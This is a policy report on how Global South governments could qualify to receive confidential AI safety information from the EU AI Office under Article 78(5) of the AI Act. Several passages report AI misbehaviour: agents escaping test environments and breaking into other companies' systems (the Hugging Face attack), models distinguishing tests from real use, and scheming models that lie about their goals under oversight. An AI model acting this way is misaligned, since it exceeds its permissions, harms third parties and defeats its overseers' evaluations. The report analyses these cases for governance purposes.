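# How Global South countries can assure partners that shared AI safety information will stay confidential and secure

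## What safety information regulators hold and why they hesitate to share it

Regulators of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) collect material from developers that the public never sees, such as test results, descriptions of safeguards and accident reports. Few governments can demand this material, but people use these developers' models almost everywhere, including in the Global South, a loose label for the developing and emerging economies of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. A government there that wants to read some of the material must first convince the regulator holding it that the contents will stay secret. Under Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only under a confidentiality arrangement, a written undertaking on how the recipient will protect and use it.

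### The parties

The information starts with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train large models and sell access to them. The EU's AI Act puts extra safety duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable general models. The law presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these extra duties (*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the official text). The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*.

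These companies file their information with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office is therefore the originating authority, meaning the regulator that holds the information and decides whether to share it. The receiving authority is the foreign public body that would get it.

AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, can hold similar material but with less power to demand it. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the Code's chairs remark, so it relies on developers to give it access. An institute in that position probably has more to lose from a leak than a regulator that can order a company to hand over documents.

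In the Global South, the authorities receiving safety information would mostly be ministries and regulators that govern models built elsewhere. Several of these governments, including those of Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, have already joined in international scientific work by nominating advisers for the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). But that report is a public synthesis of existing research, so reviewing it is weak evidence of how a ministry would handle confidential documents.

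### What the AI Office can hold

Most of the material reaches the AI Office under the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that sets out one way to meet the Act's duties. Companies must send their documents through EU SEND, a platform that, according to the European Commission, ensures their confidentiality, integrity and authenticity. The Code is specific about what the documents should contain, so it is fairly clear what information the AI Office would be sharing.

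A safety framework is a company's standing plan for managing severe risks. It describes tiers of risk, usually defined by what a model can do, and the safeguards the company would need at each tier. It also forecasts when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The AI Office gets the full, unredacted text within five business days after the company confirms it. Much of a framework is high-level description whose release would do little damage, but a rival or an investor could profit from the forecast at the developer's expense.

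Model reports reveal much more. By the time a model goes on the market (with a short extension in some cases), the company must report on its architecture, its training method and data, and its system prompt, the standing instructions it operates under. The company must also justify why the remaining risk is acceptable, say what would invalidate that justification, describe every safety measure and its limitations, and outline its technical plans for the next six months. It may redact only what national security law requires. If a report leaked, competitors would gain from the architecture and the plans. The limitations of the safeguards could help people get around them, which would harm the public.

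The same report includes the results of evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do. Developers supply all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how they ran and scored each test, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. They also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. The AI Office may come to hold results of its own. According to the law firm Sorainen, the Commission adopted procedural rules on 20 July 2026 for evaluating models itself, with access through APIs, the interfaces that outside software uses to query a model. A few raw outputs from a test on biological weapons could be more dangerous than the rest of the file. Test questions also lose their value if they leak, because later models may be trained on them.

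A serious incident report is a provider's notice to a regulator that its AI caused, or may have caused, grave harm. The deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Harm | Days to the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 |

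The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model concerned, and what the company has done or recommends that authorities do. The root cause analysis, which includes the inputs that led to the failure, can come later, but no more than 60 days after the incident is resolved. Releasing this information could hurt the victims and anyone still running a system with the same fault. The danger to those still running such a system comes mostly from the root cause analysis, so the early report is often less useful to an attacker. It is also the report another government could act on fastest.

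Security details cover the attackers a company expects to withstand, including insiders, and every measure it uses to protect the model. In its first requests to companies, the Commission also sought evidence on how they prevent theft by people or other AI systems, according to Nemko Digital, a firm that advises on AI compliance. A thief would mainly want the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. The developer would lose its product, and everyone else would be exposed to any misuse of the model.

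Some of this information eventually becomes public. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports where necessary to reduce risks. It also describes a form that documents training data, computing and energy use, among other things. Companies keep this form for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request.

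### The first requests

The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced tools for complaints and whistleblowers, so the AI Office may now hold the names of people who have reported their employers.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions concerned safety and security. Another, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time, according to The Star's *EU questions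 dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider of a general-purpose AI model "shall supply the information requested" in a letter headed "Simple request for information". Each letter must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Different rules apply to AI systems, and a company that receives a simple request about one need not reply.

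On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their AI agents, programs that act with little human supervision, had escaped test environments and entered other companies' systems. In the best-known case, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a KultureGeek article citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission received the answers on 24 November and was expected to open a formal investigation in December or January, though it had not announced one.

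The AI Office's own information is incomplete, so a foreign government that gained access to it would have an incomplete record too. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that, shortly before enforcement began, Commission officials said both companies had notified them before the incidents became public. But by November, Virkkunen acknowledged that Brussels lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

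### Why a government without a developer would want the material

Serious incident reports go to the Commission and national competent authorities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 115*. The EU AI Act does not entitle a health ministry outside the EU to a copy, even if its hospitals use the same model.

Suppose public hospitals in an African country use a foreign model to summarise patient records. After an update, the model starts to omit drug allergies from long files, and a patient in Europe dies. Under the Code, the developer has ten days after learning of its model's involvement to tell the AI Office which model failed, what happened and what it advises authorities to do. The African country's health ministry could suspend the tool the same day if it had that information, and would not need to know the model's architecture or the developer's security arrangements. Otherwise,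 it would have to rely on the developer to warn its customers, or on news reports.

Sharing safety information is harder in banking. If a certain input makes an AI customer-service agent release account details, a bank supervisor needs that input to check whether local banks are vulnerable, but a thief could use it to rob them.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI adoption is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, against more than 50 per cent in some countries. Exposure may still be significant where adoption is low, because the share of people who use AI is a poor guide to what a hospital network or a bank has built into its systems. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. This makes records from after release more valuable, but a foreign ministry is less likely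 to see those than any others.

European officials accept part of this argument. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to recur, and that Brussels is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

### Four ways confidence can fail

The Code's chairs urged the AI Office to work closely with other jurisdictions "while respecting trade secrets and being mindful of security risks", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of their statement. Much of the benefit of sharing information goes to the other country, but if a document leaks, the AI Office cannot get it back and has to answer to the company concerned, and perhaps to that company's government.

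Theft is the most familiar danger. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service could break into the receiving authority's systems and copy the file, even if the officials there have done nothing wrong. Each new copy gives thieves another place to try, and they tend to target the least secure.

Leaks come from people who already have access, such as an official who sends a model report to the wrong address or a contractor who sells it to a competitor. The usual legal safeguard is professional secrecy, a duty on officials, backed by sanctions, not to disclose what they learn in their work. This duty deters deliberate leaks more than it prevents accidental ones, which require training and systems that make mistakes difficult.

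Domestic law can also compel disclosure. If a journalist files a freedom-of-information request, or a court or parliamentary committee orders the ministry to produce a document, the ministry has to comply, even if a minister sincerely promised to keep it secret. Strong transparency laws, though good for domestic government, therefore give foreign partners a reason to withhold information. The remedy is a legal exemption for information received in confidence from abroad, which better security cannot replace.

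Finally, a receiving authority can keep a document secret and still misuse it. It might pass a developer's six-month plans to a national AI company, or let a security service study a model's weak points to exploit them. It might also fine the developer based on an incident report. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a company that expected foreign penalties would have reason to write less detailed reports, which would also hurt the AI Office. This kind of misuse is the hardest to detect because no stolen or published document turns up.

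### Trade secrets, personal data and classified information

The protection a file needs also depends on whose secret it contains. Trade secrets, such as model architecture, training methods and development plans, belong to the company. The law protects them because their secrecy gives them commercial value, which a single publication can permanently destroy.

Personal data concern identifiable people, such as the patient in an incident report or a user whose conversation with a model appears in the evidence. Data protection law applies whether or not the information has commercial value, and the person may not know the file exists. Removing names and other identifying details often solves the problem, but this rarely works for trade secrets. The Code already tells companies to redact incident reports as far as other EU law requires.

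Classified information has a formal security grade from a government, and only vetted people may read it, under fixed handling rules. The government that graded it normally decides whether to release it, whatever the developer or the AI Office would prefer. Some of it may never reach the AI Office, because companies can black out what their national security laws require and can run tests with stand-ins for classified material. To receive any that does, a ministry would have to do more than promise to guard commercial secrets. A single model report could contain both a developer's trade secrets and a government's classified findings.

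## What EU law requires before confidential material leaves the Union

Different parts of EU law govern the release of trade secrets, personal data and classified findings. A country seeking AI safety information will first encounter Article 78(5) of the AI Act, because it covers confidential information in general. The rules on how EU institutions handle personal data and classified information add further conditions.

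### The wording of Article 78(5)

Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of third countries (states outside the EU) where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. They must first conclude a bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality".

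Most importantly for an applicant, the article uses the word "may", so it permits sharing but gives nobody a right to receive anything. The Commission could refuse a country that met every condition, and the Act gives that country no way to contest the refusal.

Member states have the same power to share, which could matter for serious incident reports because national authorities also receive them. In principle, a Spanish regulator could make an arrangement with its Brazilian counterpart and pass on a report it holds. But the Commission holds most of the material on general-purpose models, and nothing in the article suggests that an arrangement with the Spanish regulator would cover the Commission's files.

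The condition "where necessary" rules out sharing as a courtesy or for general education, but it does not specify whose need counts. On a narrow reading, the exchange must help the Commission apply the AI Act, for instance because the foreign regulator can supply evidence in return. On a broader reading, it is enough that a foreign ministry needs the information to protect its own patients. The text allows both readings, so a prudent applicant would try to satisfy the narrow one. Necessity also limits what can be shared. A health ministry with a faulty hospital tool would struggle to explain why it needed the developer's plans for the next six months. If a non-confidential summary would be enough, the AI Office can send it to any country, because Article 78 restricts only confidential information.

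Because Article 78(5) refers to international and trade agreements, the Commission cannot use it to get around promises it has made elsewhere. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement on intellectual property obliges members to protect undisclosed business information, and some EU trade agreements, including the one with the United Kingdom, limit when a government may demand source code. Such clauses usually leave regulators room to do their work, so they are more likely to reduce what can be shared than to prevent sharing altogether. A country with no EU trade agreement does not seem to be at a disadvantage, since the Commission only has to respect whatever relevant provisions exist.

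The Act does not define "regulatory authorities". The term plainly excludes companies, universities and campaign groups, but it is not limited to AI regulators. A bank supervisor or medicines agency could therefore qualify, which helps countries that have no AI authority. A ministry probably qualifies too if it issues or enforces binding rules.

AI safety institutes are a harder case because an institute that tests models but has no power to give orders is not a regulator in the ordinary sense, however good its security is. The legislators chose the word "regulatory", which has to exclude some bodies. There is still a sensible policy argument for including the institute, since the article arguably exists to help public bodies manage risk and the institute may be the only one in the country whose staff can understand an evaluation. A government could give its institute formal powers. It would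 be quicker for a ministry to receive the file and let the institute's experts read it under the ministry's authority, but the arrangement would need to name the institute and permit onward disclosure, in which the recipient passes the information to another body.

The arrangement must also be concluded, which excludes joint statements, promises to cooperate and talks in progress. "Arrangement" is a broader term than "agreement", so a memorandum between two authorities may be enough without a treaty. But a memorandum cannot override a freedom-of-information law or a court order, so it would be enough only for a country whose statutes already exempt information received in confidence from abroad. Any other country would first have to change its law, or sign a treaty that has the force of law at home. Several small states could share some of the work by negotiating one multilateral text, though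 each would still have to meet the standard.

The Act does not define "adequate", list criteria for it or set out a procedure for deciding whether protection is adequate. In EU data protection law, the word has a strict meaning. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, the Commission can declare a country's protection of such data adequate only if it is essentially equivalent to the EU's. If the same meaning applied under the Act, an applicant would have to show that its secrecy laws protect information about as well as European ones.

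There are reasons to doubt that the strict test applies to Article 78(5). The EU's courts developed it to protect a fundamental right of individuals, while much of what the AI Office holds is commercial information. Article 78(5) also requires the guarantee to come from the arrangement, whereas data protection law looks at the country's whole legal system, so good drafting might make up for some gaps in national law. And "adequate" confidentiality cannot mean absolute confidentiality, because the EU's own law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001, requires institutions to release even commercially sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Still, a country would do well to prepare for the strict reading, because the AI Office has good reason to be cautious.

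### What Article 78 requires inside the Union

The rest of Article 78 sets out how the Union's own authorities must treat confidential information, and it is the best available guide to what the Commission would expect of anyone else. Paragraph 1 applies to everybody involved in applying the Act. In the text adopted in 2024, they must protect:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
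- the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

A foreign authority that promised to protect only trade secrets would therefore leave most of the list uncovered. Suppose the AI Office told a partner authority what it had asked a developer about an incident, and an official at the partner authority mentioned the questions to the developer's local lobbyist. The official would have disclosed no trade secret, but the developer might learn where the investigation was heading.

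The European Commission's *Recital 167*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives the purpose of these duties as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between Union and national authorities. It does not mention third countries, so it does not help determine what "adequate" means for them.

Under paragraph 2, authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and they must delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. A foreign ministry may find deletion the hardest to promise. Many countries have archive laws that oblige ministries to keep official records for years, and a deleted document can survive in backups and email. The ministry would have to show that its archive law allows an exception, or avoid holding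 a copy.

Under paragraph 3, an authority that has received information in confidence from a national authority must sometimes consult that authority before disclosing it. This rule covers only high-risk AI systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use, and it applies only when disclosure would endanger public or national security. The authority must also consult the deployer, the organisation using the system, but it does not need the consent of either. The paragraph does not mention information that a developer has filed with the AI Office. A foreign authority could easily offer more protection, for instance by promising to pass nothing on without the AI Office's written consent.

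Paragraph 4 preserves existing rights and duties to exchange information and circulate warnings, including across borders. It seems unlikely to give a government a way around paragraph 5 in an emergency, because it creates no new power and qualifies only paragraphs 1 to 3.

### How the article reaches general-purpose models

Article 78 covers most of the material that the AI Office obtains about general-purpose models, although it stands in a part of the Act that deals largely with the inspection of AI systems. Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers of these models, such as documenting how they trained them, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) require the authorities to treat whatever they obtain under each article, including trade secrets, in line with the confidentiality obligations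 in Article 78.

Madden, who works at IBM, explains in *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege* that the AI Office may also request the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55 and assess any additional information needed to prove compliance. Madden also advises companies on possible exceptions for legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and their clients, so some documents may never reach the AI Office. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) do not cover answers to formal requests under Article 91 or information from the AI Office's own tests under Article 92, but Article 78(1) does, because it applies to anything the Commission obtains in carrying out its tasks.

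A developer that wanted to block the transfer of its file could also make a weak argument that the AI Office must keep general-purpose model files secret but has no power to share them. It would argue that the two clauses import only the confidentiality "obligations" of Article 78, whereas paragraph 5 is a permission. The argument is weak because paragraph 5 covers confidential information of every kind and makes no exception for models. But no court appears to have ruled on it, and the first developer to object to a transfer would have an incentive to raise it.

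### The missing precedent

A web search on 4 December 2026 found no arrangement under Article 78(5) with any country, and no published test for what counts as adequate confidentiality. Either may still exist, since one search could have missed it and authorities do not always publish such documents. The AI Office cooperates on safety with bodies in Singapore and India, but this does not show that an arrangement exists, because authorities can compare testing methods without exchanging confidential files.

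A government that applied today would therefore have no example to copy. Other EU laws offer more help. For example, national supervisors of crypto-assets have a template they should use where possible for arrangements with foreign counterparts, according to Springlex (2025), an unofficial online edition of EU legislation.

The AI Office has rules for sharing confidential files with its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. Under Springlex's *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information*, only the expert appointed to lead an inquiry and the named contributors get access, and only for a limited time. The lead expert must first declare that they will use the information solely for the stated purposes, and describe how they will keep it confidential. A foreign state's position is different, since the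 Commission selects these experts and a foreign state is not accountable to the EU. But a ministry could offer the same conditions without waiting for new legislation, by naming the readers, setting an end date, limiting use to stated purposes and describing its safeguards in writing.

### Personal data

If a file contains personal data, the Commission must also comply with Regulation 2018/1725, the counterpart of the General Data Protection Regulation for EU institutions. Under the two-step test described by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the processing must be lawful, and the transfer abroad must then have its own legal ground.

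The simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the Commission recognises another country's data protection as adequate. Only a limited number of countries have one, including Argentina and Uruguay, and these decisions often cover only certain sectors. A country without one can rely on appropriate safeguards, as long as the people concerned have enforceable rights and effective remedies. Two public authorities can put the safeguards in a legally binding instrument, which needs no further approval, or in an administrative arrangement, which the EDPS must authorise. The Regulation also allows exceptions for particular situations, such as important reasons of public interest. These might justify one urgent transfer but are a poor basis for regular exchange.

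In December 2025 the EDPS adopted a model administrative arrangement for transfers to public authorities in third countries. Institutions do not have to use it, and using it does not guarantee approval. The EDPS still expects a transfer impact assessment, which examines whether the laws of the recipient's country, or of any country to which the recipient might pass the data, would undermine the safeguards. If those laws restrict privacy more than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, the institution must find effective supplementary measures or abandon the transfer. A sweeping surveillance law could therefore hold up an incident report that names a patient, even if the health ministry requesting it had an excellent record.

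The purpose condition is the one most likely to defeat an AI request. According to the EDPS, an EU institution may send personal data abroad only for purposes without which it could not carry out its own tasks. The Commission must therefore show that it needs the transfer for its own work. In the hospital example from the previous section, the African health ministry wants to protect patients in its own country, but the AI Office would have to explain why its work in Brussels depended on sending the dead patient's details. Usually the AI Office should send an anonymised report instead, because the ministry can act on a report that identifies nobody, and the Regulation does not cover properly anonymised information. Conversations between users and a model are harder to anonymise, because people tell these systems a great deal about themselves.

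The rules on personal data allow a wider range of recipients than the AI Act does. The EDPS lets the recipient's domestic law determine what counts as a public body, and gives executive agencies, universities and hospitals as examples. A safety institute could therefore be a suitable recipient of personal data without being a regulatory authority under Article 78(5) of the AI Act.

Showing a document on a screen does not avoid these rules either. The EDPS's *International Transfers*, a list of its authorisations, includes remote access to a Commission IT tool by the agencies that run the Erasmus+ exchange programme in Türkiye, Serbia and North Macedonia. Those agencies process data under contractual clauses, so a foreign regulator would need a different instrument. But remote access by an official in Nairobi would presumably count as a transfer too.

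Between the adoption of the model and May 2026, the list shows one authorisation for an arrangement based on an EDPS model. It lets the European Medicines Agency send data to a directorate of the Council of Europe for a programme that samples and tests medicines. Because the recipient is a European international organisation, a ministry in Africa or Asia can infer little from this case about its own chances.

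The AI Office could at least negotiate the terms for trade secrets and personal data together, putting the first in the main part of a single text and the second in an annex. The EDPS allows the parties to annex its model arrangement to a wider one, provided that the other provisions do not contradict it, and encourages institutions to consult it informally while they negotiate.

### Classified information and the talks with India

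The EU's rules on classified information are stricter but also clearer. The *Council Decision of 23 September 2013 on the security rules* (Decision 2013/488/EU) applies to the Council of the European Union, its preparatory bodies and its General Secretariat. The Commission has separate rules for its own classified files, but the EU's agreements with other countries normally cover both institutions.

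Article 13 of the decision offers two ways to set up an exchange. The Union can conclude a security of information agreement, which sets binding rules for how each side protects the other's classified material. For documents that are generally no higher than RESTREINT UE/EU RESTRICTED, the lowest of the EU's four grades, the Council's Secretary-General can sign an administrative arrangement instead. In both cases the recipient must apply minimum standards "no less stringent" than the EU's own, whereas applicants for AI safety information have no such benchmark to work towards.

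After an agreement is concluded, the security authorities on each side write implementing arrangements that settle the practical procedures for handling and sending documents. European inspectors then visit to assess whether the recipient's security measures are effective. A government therefore has to let them see its secure rooms and networks, as a description is not enough.

Even after this, the Council of the European Union decides on each release separately, considering the content, the recipient's need to know and the advantage to the Union. If the information originated elsewhere, the General Secretariat must first obtain the originator's written consent. The EU would therefore need US approval before sharing a US-classified finding with a third country, even one with which it had good relations.

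India's case gives an idea of how long it takes to start negotiations. In November 2025, a draft decision to authorise talks with India was before the Council's Security Committee (Council of the European Union, *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations*, 2025). Two months later, at a summit in New Delhi, leaders welcomed "the launch of negotiations on a Security of Information Agreement" (Council of the European Union, *India-EU Joint Statement*, 2026).

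The launch seems to have been mostly political. Some weeks after the summit, the Hindustan Times' *India and EU set to start talks amid efforts to ink FTA* cited unnamed people who still expected negotiations to begin "in the coming weeks" and hoped to finish by the end of the year. Indian and EU officials met again on 27 November 2026 and noted their progress and the "importance of concluding" the agreement, according to ETV Bharat's *Ukraine, Defence Cooperation, Indo-Pacific Security Dominate India-EU Foreign Policy Talks* (2026). India was therefore still negotiating a year after the draft mandate, despite its size and the personal backing of the EU's leaders.

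The agreement may also do little for AI safety. The EU uses these agreements when it regularly exchanges classified information with a country (Kumar, 2026, *India, EU sign first comprehensive defence and security agreement*). India and the EU want theirs mainly for security and defence. AI safety appears in a separate agenda, *Towards 2030* (European Union and India, 2026), which leaders endorsed at the summit but which is not legally binding. It calls for closer collaboration on safety, testing and evaluation between the AI Office and two Indian bodies, the National AI Mission and the AI Safety Institute.

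Neither plan gives access to the AI Office's files. Even after India has its agreement on classified information, it will still need an Article 78(5) arrangement to read an unclassified model report containing trade secrets. One of the AI Office's named partners is a safety institute, which may not count as a regulatory authority. India would probably get further by asking for a short confidentiality arrangement between the AI Office and an Indian ministry or regulator with binding powers. It could then cite that agreement, and especially any assessment visits, as evidence that Indian officials handle sensitive documents well.

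Few governments in the Global South have India's diplomatic weight, and most would do better to leave classified material out of a first request.

### The complaint that Article 78 protects too much

Some lawyers think European law already protects companies' secrets too much. Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that under Article 78, regulators can get only what is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define, while a company can often delay them simply by claiming that something is confidential. Regulators may then have to go to court to see the material they are supposed to assess.

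Gauci, the managing partner of a Maltese law firm, attributes the problem to a failure to distinguish between publishing an algorithm, which can destroy its commercial value, and showing it to an official bound to secrecy, which need not. Competition law already has procedures for confidential disclosure, such as confidentiality rings, which restrict sensitive evidence to a few named people. Gauci finds nothing comparable in the Act.

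Gauci supports his case with *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it affected, saying its method was secret. The Court held that trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal, and that a supervisory authority or a court, not the company, must weigh the interests in each case. Gauci wants to build the same approach into Article 78. The law would presume in favour of disclosure, and firms would have to prove specific harm. They would have 30 days to substantiate a claim of confidentiality, and if they failed, the material would go automatically to the regulator in a secure environment.

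A defender of the Act could reply that Article 78 requires the authorities to keep secrets and ask only for what they need, but does not entitle a company to withhold a document. For general-purpose models, Articles 53(7) and 55(3) assume that the AI Office will receive trade secrets, and a provider that answers a formal request incompletely risks a fine. The interests that confidentiality must protect also include the effective implementation of the Act. The access rules for the scientific panel provide some of the procedure that Gauci finds lacking, at least for general-purpose models. *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned a person's right to an explanation under data protection law, so it is a stretch to read it as a ruling on what regulators may see, let alone on what they may send abroad.

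This reply is persuasive as applied to the AI Office, which has strong powers over a small number of companies. It is less persuasive for a national authority with few technical staff dealing with a firm that marks every page confidential. Gauci himself attributes part of the problem to regulators' lack of resources.

Strong confidentiality protection probably helps foreign governments by encouraging developers to write fuller reports. But excessive claims of secrecy hurt these governments more than they hurt the AI Office, which can still read a page that a developer has wrongly marked confidential. A ministry in Accra or Dhaka needs an Article 78(5) arrangement first. If companies had to justify each claim within 30 days, some of the information would turn out not to be secret, and the AI Office could then send it to any government, even one without an arrangement.

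## What researchers propose to share and what AI authorities exchange today

Article 78(5) of the AI Act sets the terms on which the Commission may share a confidential file, but it does not specify which files are worth sharing. Several researchers have tried to classify AI safety information by how dangerous it would be to share. Most of what AI authorities are publicly known to have exchanged is low-risk by their classifications, so there is little evidence of how a government in the Global South would handle riskier information.

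### Sorting information by what a leak would cost

At the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, members committed to share research findings, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools "as appropriate". In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) tries to work out what is appropriate for the British and American institutes, whose countries are home to leading AI companies.

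Thurnherr first requires that sharing help institutes trust one another, add to their abilities or bring their views of the risks closer together. Thurnherr then asks whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, since companies that feel exposed may stop cooperating, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. Thurnherr uses the answers to place each kind of information in one of three tiers.

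"No Brainers" are things the institutes should share by default, such as lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and testing software like Britain's Inspect platform. A rival or an attacker would gain little from any of these.

The institutes should decide case by case what to share in the "Gray Area," where Thurnherr puts early research results, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed evaluation methods, and test results on models already in use. Evaluation methods are a difficult case because testers have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to measure them, and a criminal could use the same techniques.

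The institutes should not share "High Trust" information with the network for now, though they might share it with "specific trusted allies". This information includes model weights and other company secrets, access to unreleased models, and detailed reports on cyber incidents at leading AI companies. Pre-release test results count as High Trust until the model is released, then move to the Gray Area.

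By these tests, model reports sent to the AI Office are High Trust because they describe architecture and training methods. Safety frameworks would fall in the Gray Area because they contain forecasts. Serious incident reports are harder to classify because their sensitivity varies. A detailed account of how thieves entered a developer's network would be High Trust. An early notice that a model omits drug allergies from patient files reveals no trade secret and is of little use to an attacker, so it might even be safe to share by default once the patient's details are removed. Thurnherr also accepts that institutes could share less detailed reports of cyber incidents.

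Thurnherr based the tiers on judgement, without data on how often shared information leaks or how much harm the leaks do. Thurnherr calls the results preliminary and warns that sensitivity varies within the broad categories, so one set of test results can be far more sensitive than another. The advice also reflects institutes' dependence on companies' goodwill, which Thurnherr expects to matter less if institutes gain powers to compel disclosure. The AI Office already has such powers, so developers could still respond to a leak by writing less detailed reports, but they could not stop reporting. The danger that a leak would help someone misuse a model is the same regardless of who holds the information.

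The main gap for a country seeking access is that Thurnherr's two tests are almost entirely about the information, not the recipient. Trusted allies may get High Trust material, but the framework does not specify how a country becomes a trusted ally.

### Matching protection to sensitivity

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) places more weight on the recipient's own conduct. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They want developers to report warning signs before they release a model, and safety institutes to alert one another when those signs appear.

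They break a dangerous ability down into the simpler abilities that a model would need first, and arrange these in zones leading up to a red line. One of their examples is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model that can reason about other people's power to affect it is in an early zone, while one that can lie about its goals under strong oversight is close to the red line. Developers would report each step when they first detect it.

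As findings approach the red line, the institute receiving them has to apply tighter security. It might start by marking documents as controlled and later classify them. An institute would pass findings to a foreign counterpart only if that counterpart could guarantee appropriate security. These graduated requirements suit a country with modest means better than a single standard would, because it could qualify for early-zone findings first and improve its systems before asking for more.

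Classification could also help a country withhold shared information from freedom-of-information requests, since British and American law exempts information whose secrecy protects national security. A country with a similar exemption could use it for the most dangerous findings. The exemption would be poorly suited to ordinary trade secrets, since disclosing them rarely threatens national security.

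Pistillo and Stix borrow another idea from intelligence agencies, which write some reports with a "tearline". The part below the line gives partners the substance they need to act, without revealing sources or methods. The AI Office could prepare incident reports this way. A health ministry would get the name of the model, the fault and the recommended action, while the inputs that triggered the failure stayed in Brussels. Writing the shareable part would take AI Office staff time, but the ministry would have to prove much less about its ability to protect confidential information.

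The proposal fits European law less well on who should receive the files. It favours safety institutes, partly because most have no power to punish, so companies can speak to them freely. But Article 78(5) permits sharing with "regulatory authorities", which may exclude these institutes. The AI Office poses a similar problem because it both tests models and enforces the law, so the proposal suggests a firewall between the two roles. A ministry outside the EU could do the same by letting a few technical staff read the files and barring them from passing the contents to colleagues who impose fines.

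The researchers' examples of secure exchange come largely from rich countries with long-standing ties, such as the EU's agreements with Britain and the United States on classified information. Few governments in the Global South have anything similar to build on, so most would have to start with material that needs no classification.

### Which incidents another country should hear about

An AI incident may be worth reporting abroad before anyone has decided how much detail to include. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents.

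Their criteria form a flowchart. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls within the rules. They immediately escalate any incident involving help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control over its model, even if nobody has yet been harmed. Otherwise they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause, then judge how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it can be reversed. The final criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

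Five of the ten incidents, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign, called for international coordination, and the researchers discarded three. The other two called only for an alert, which means that other countries need information or practical support. In one of them, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database, which had caused little harm so far but could cause a great deal. An alert is probably what most foreign ministries would want from the AI Office.

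The AI Office might never receive a report of such a case because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, nearly all the AI Act's categories of serious incident require harm to have happened already. The Code of Practice seems to narrow this gap for companies that follow it by setting a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Near misses of other kinds could still go unreported.

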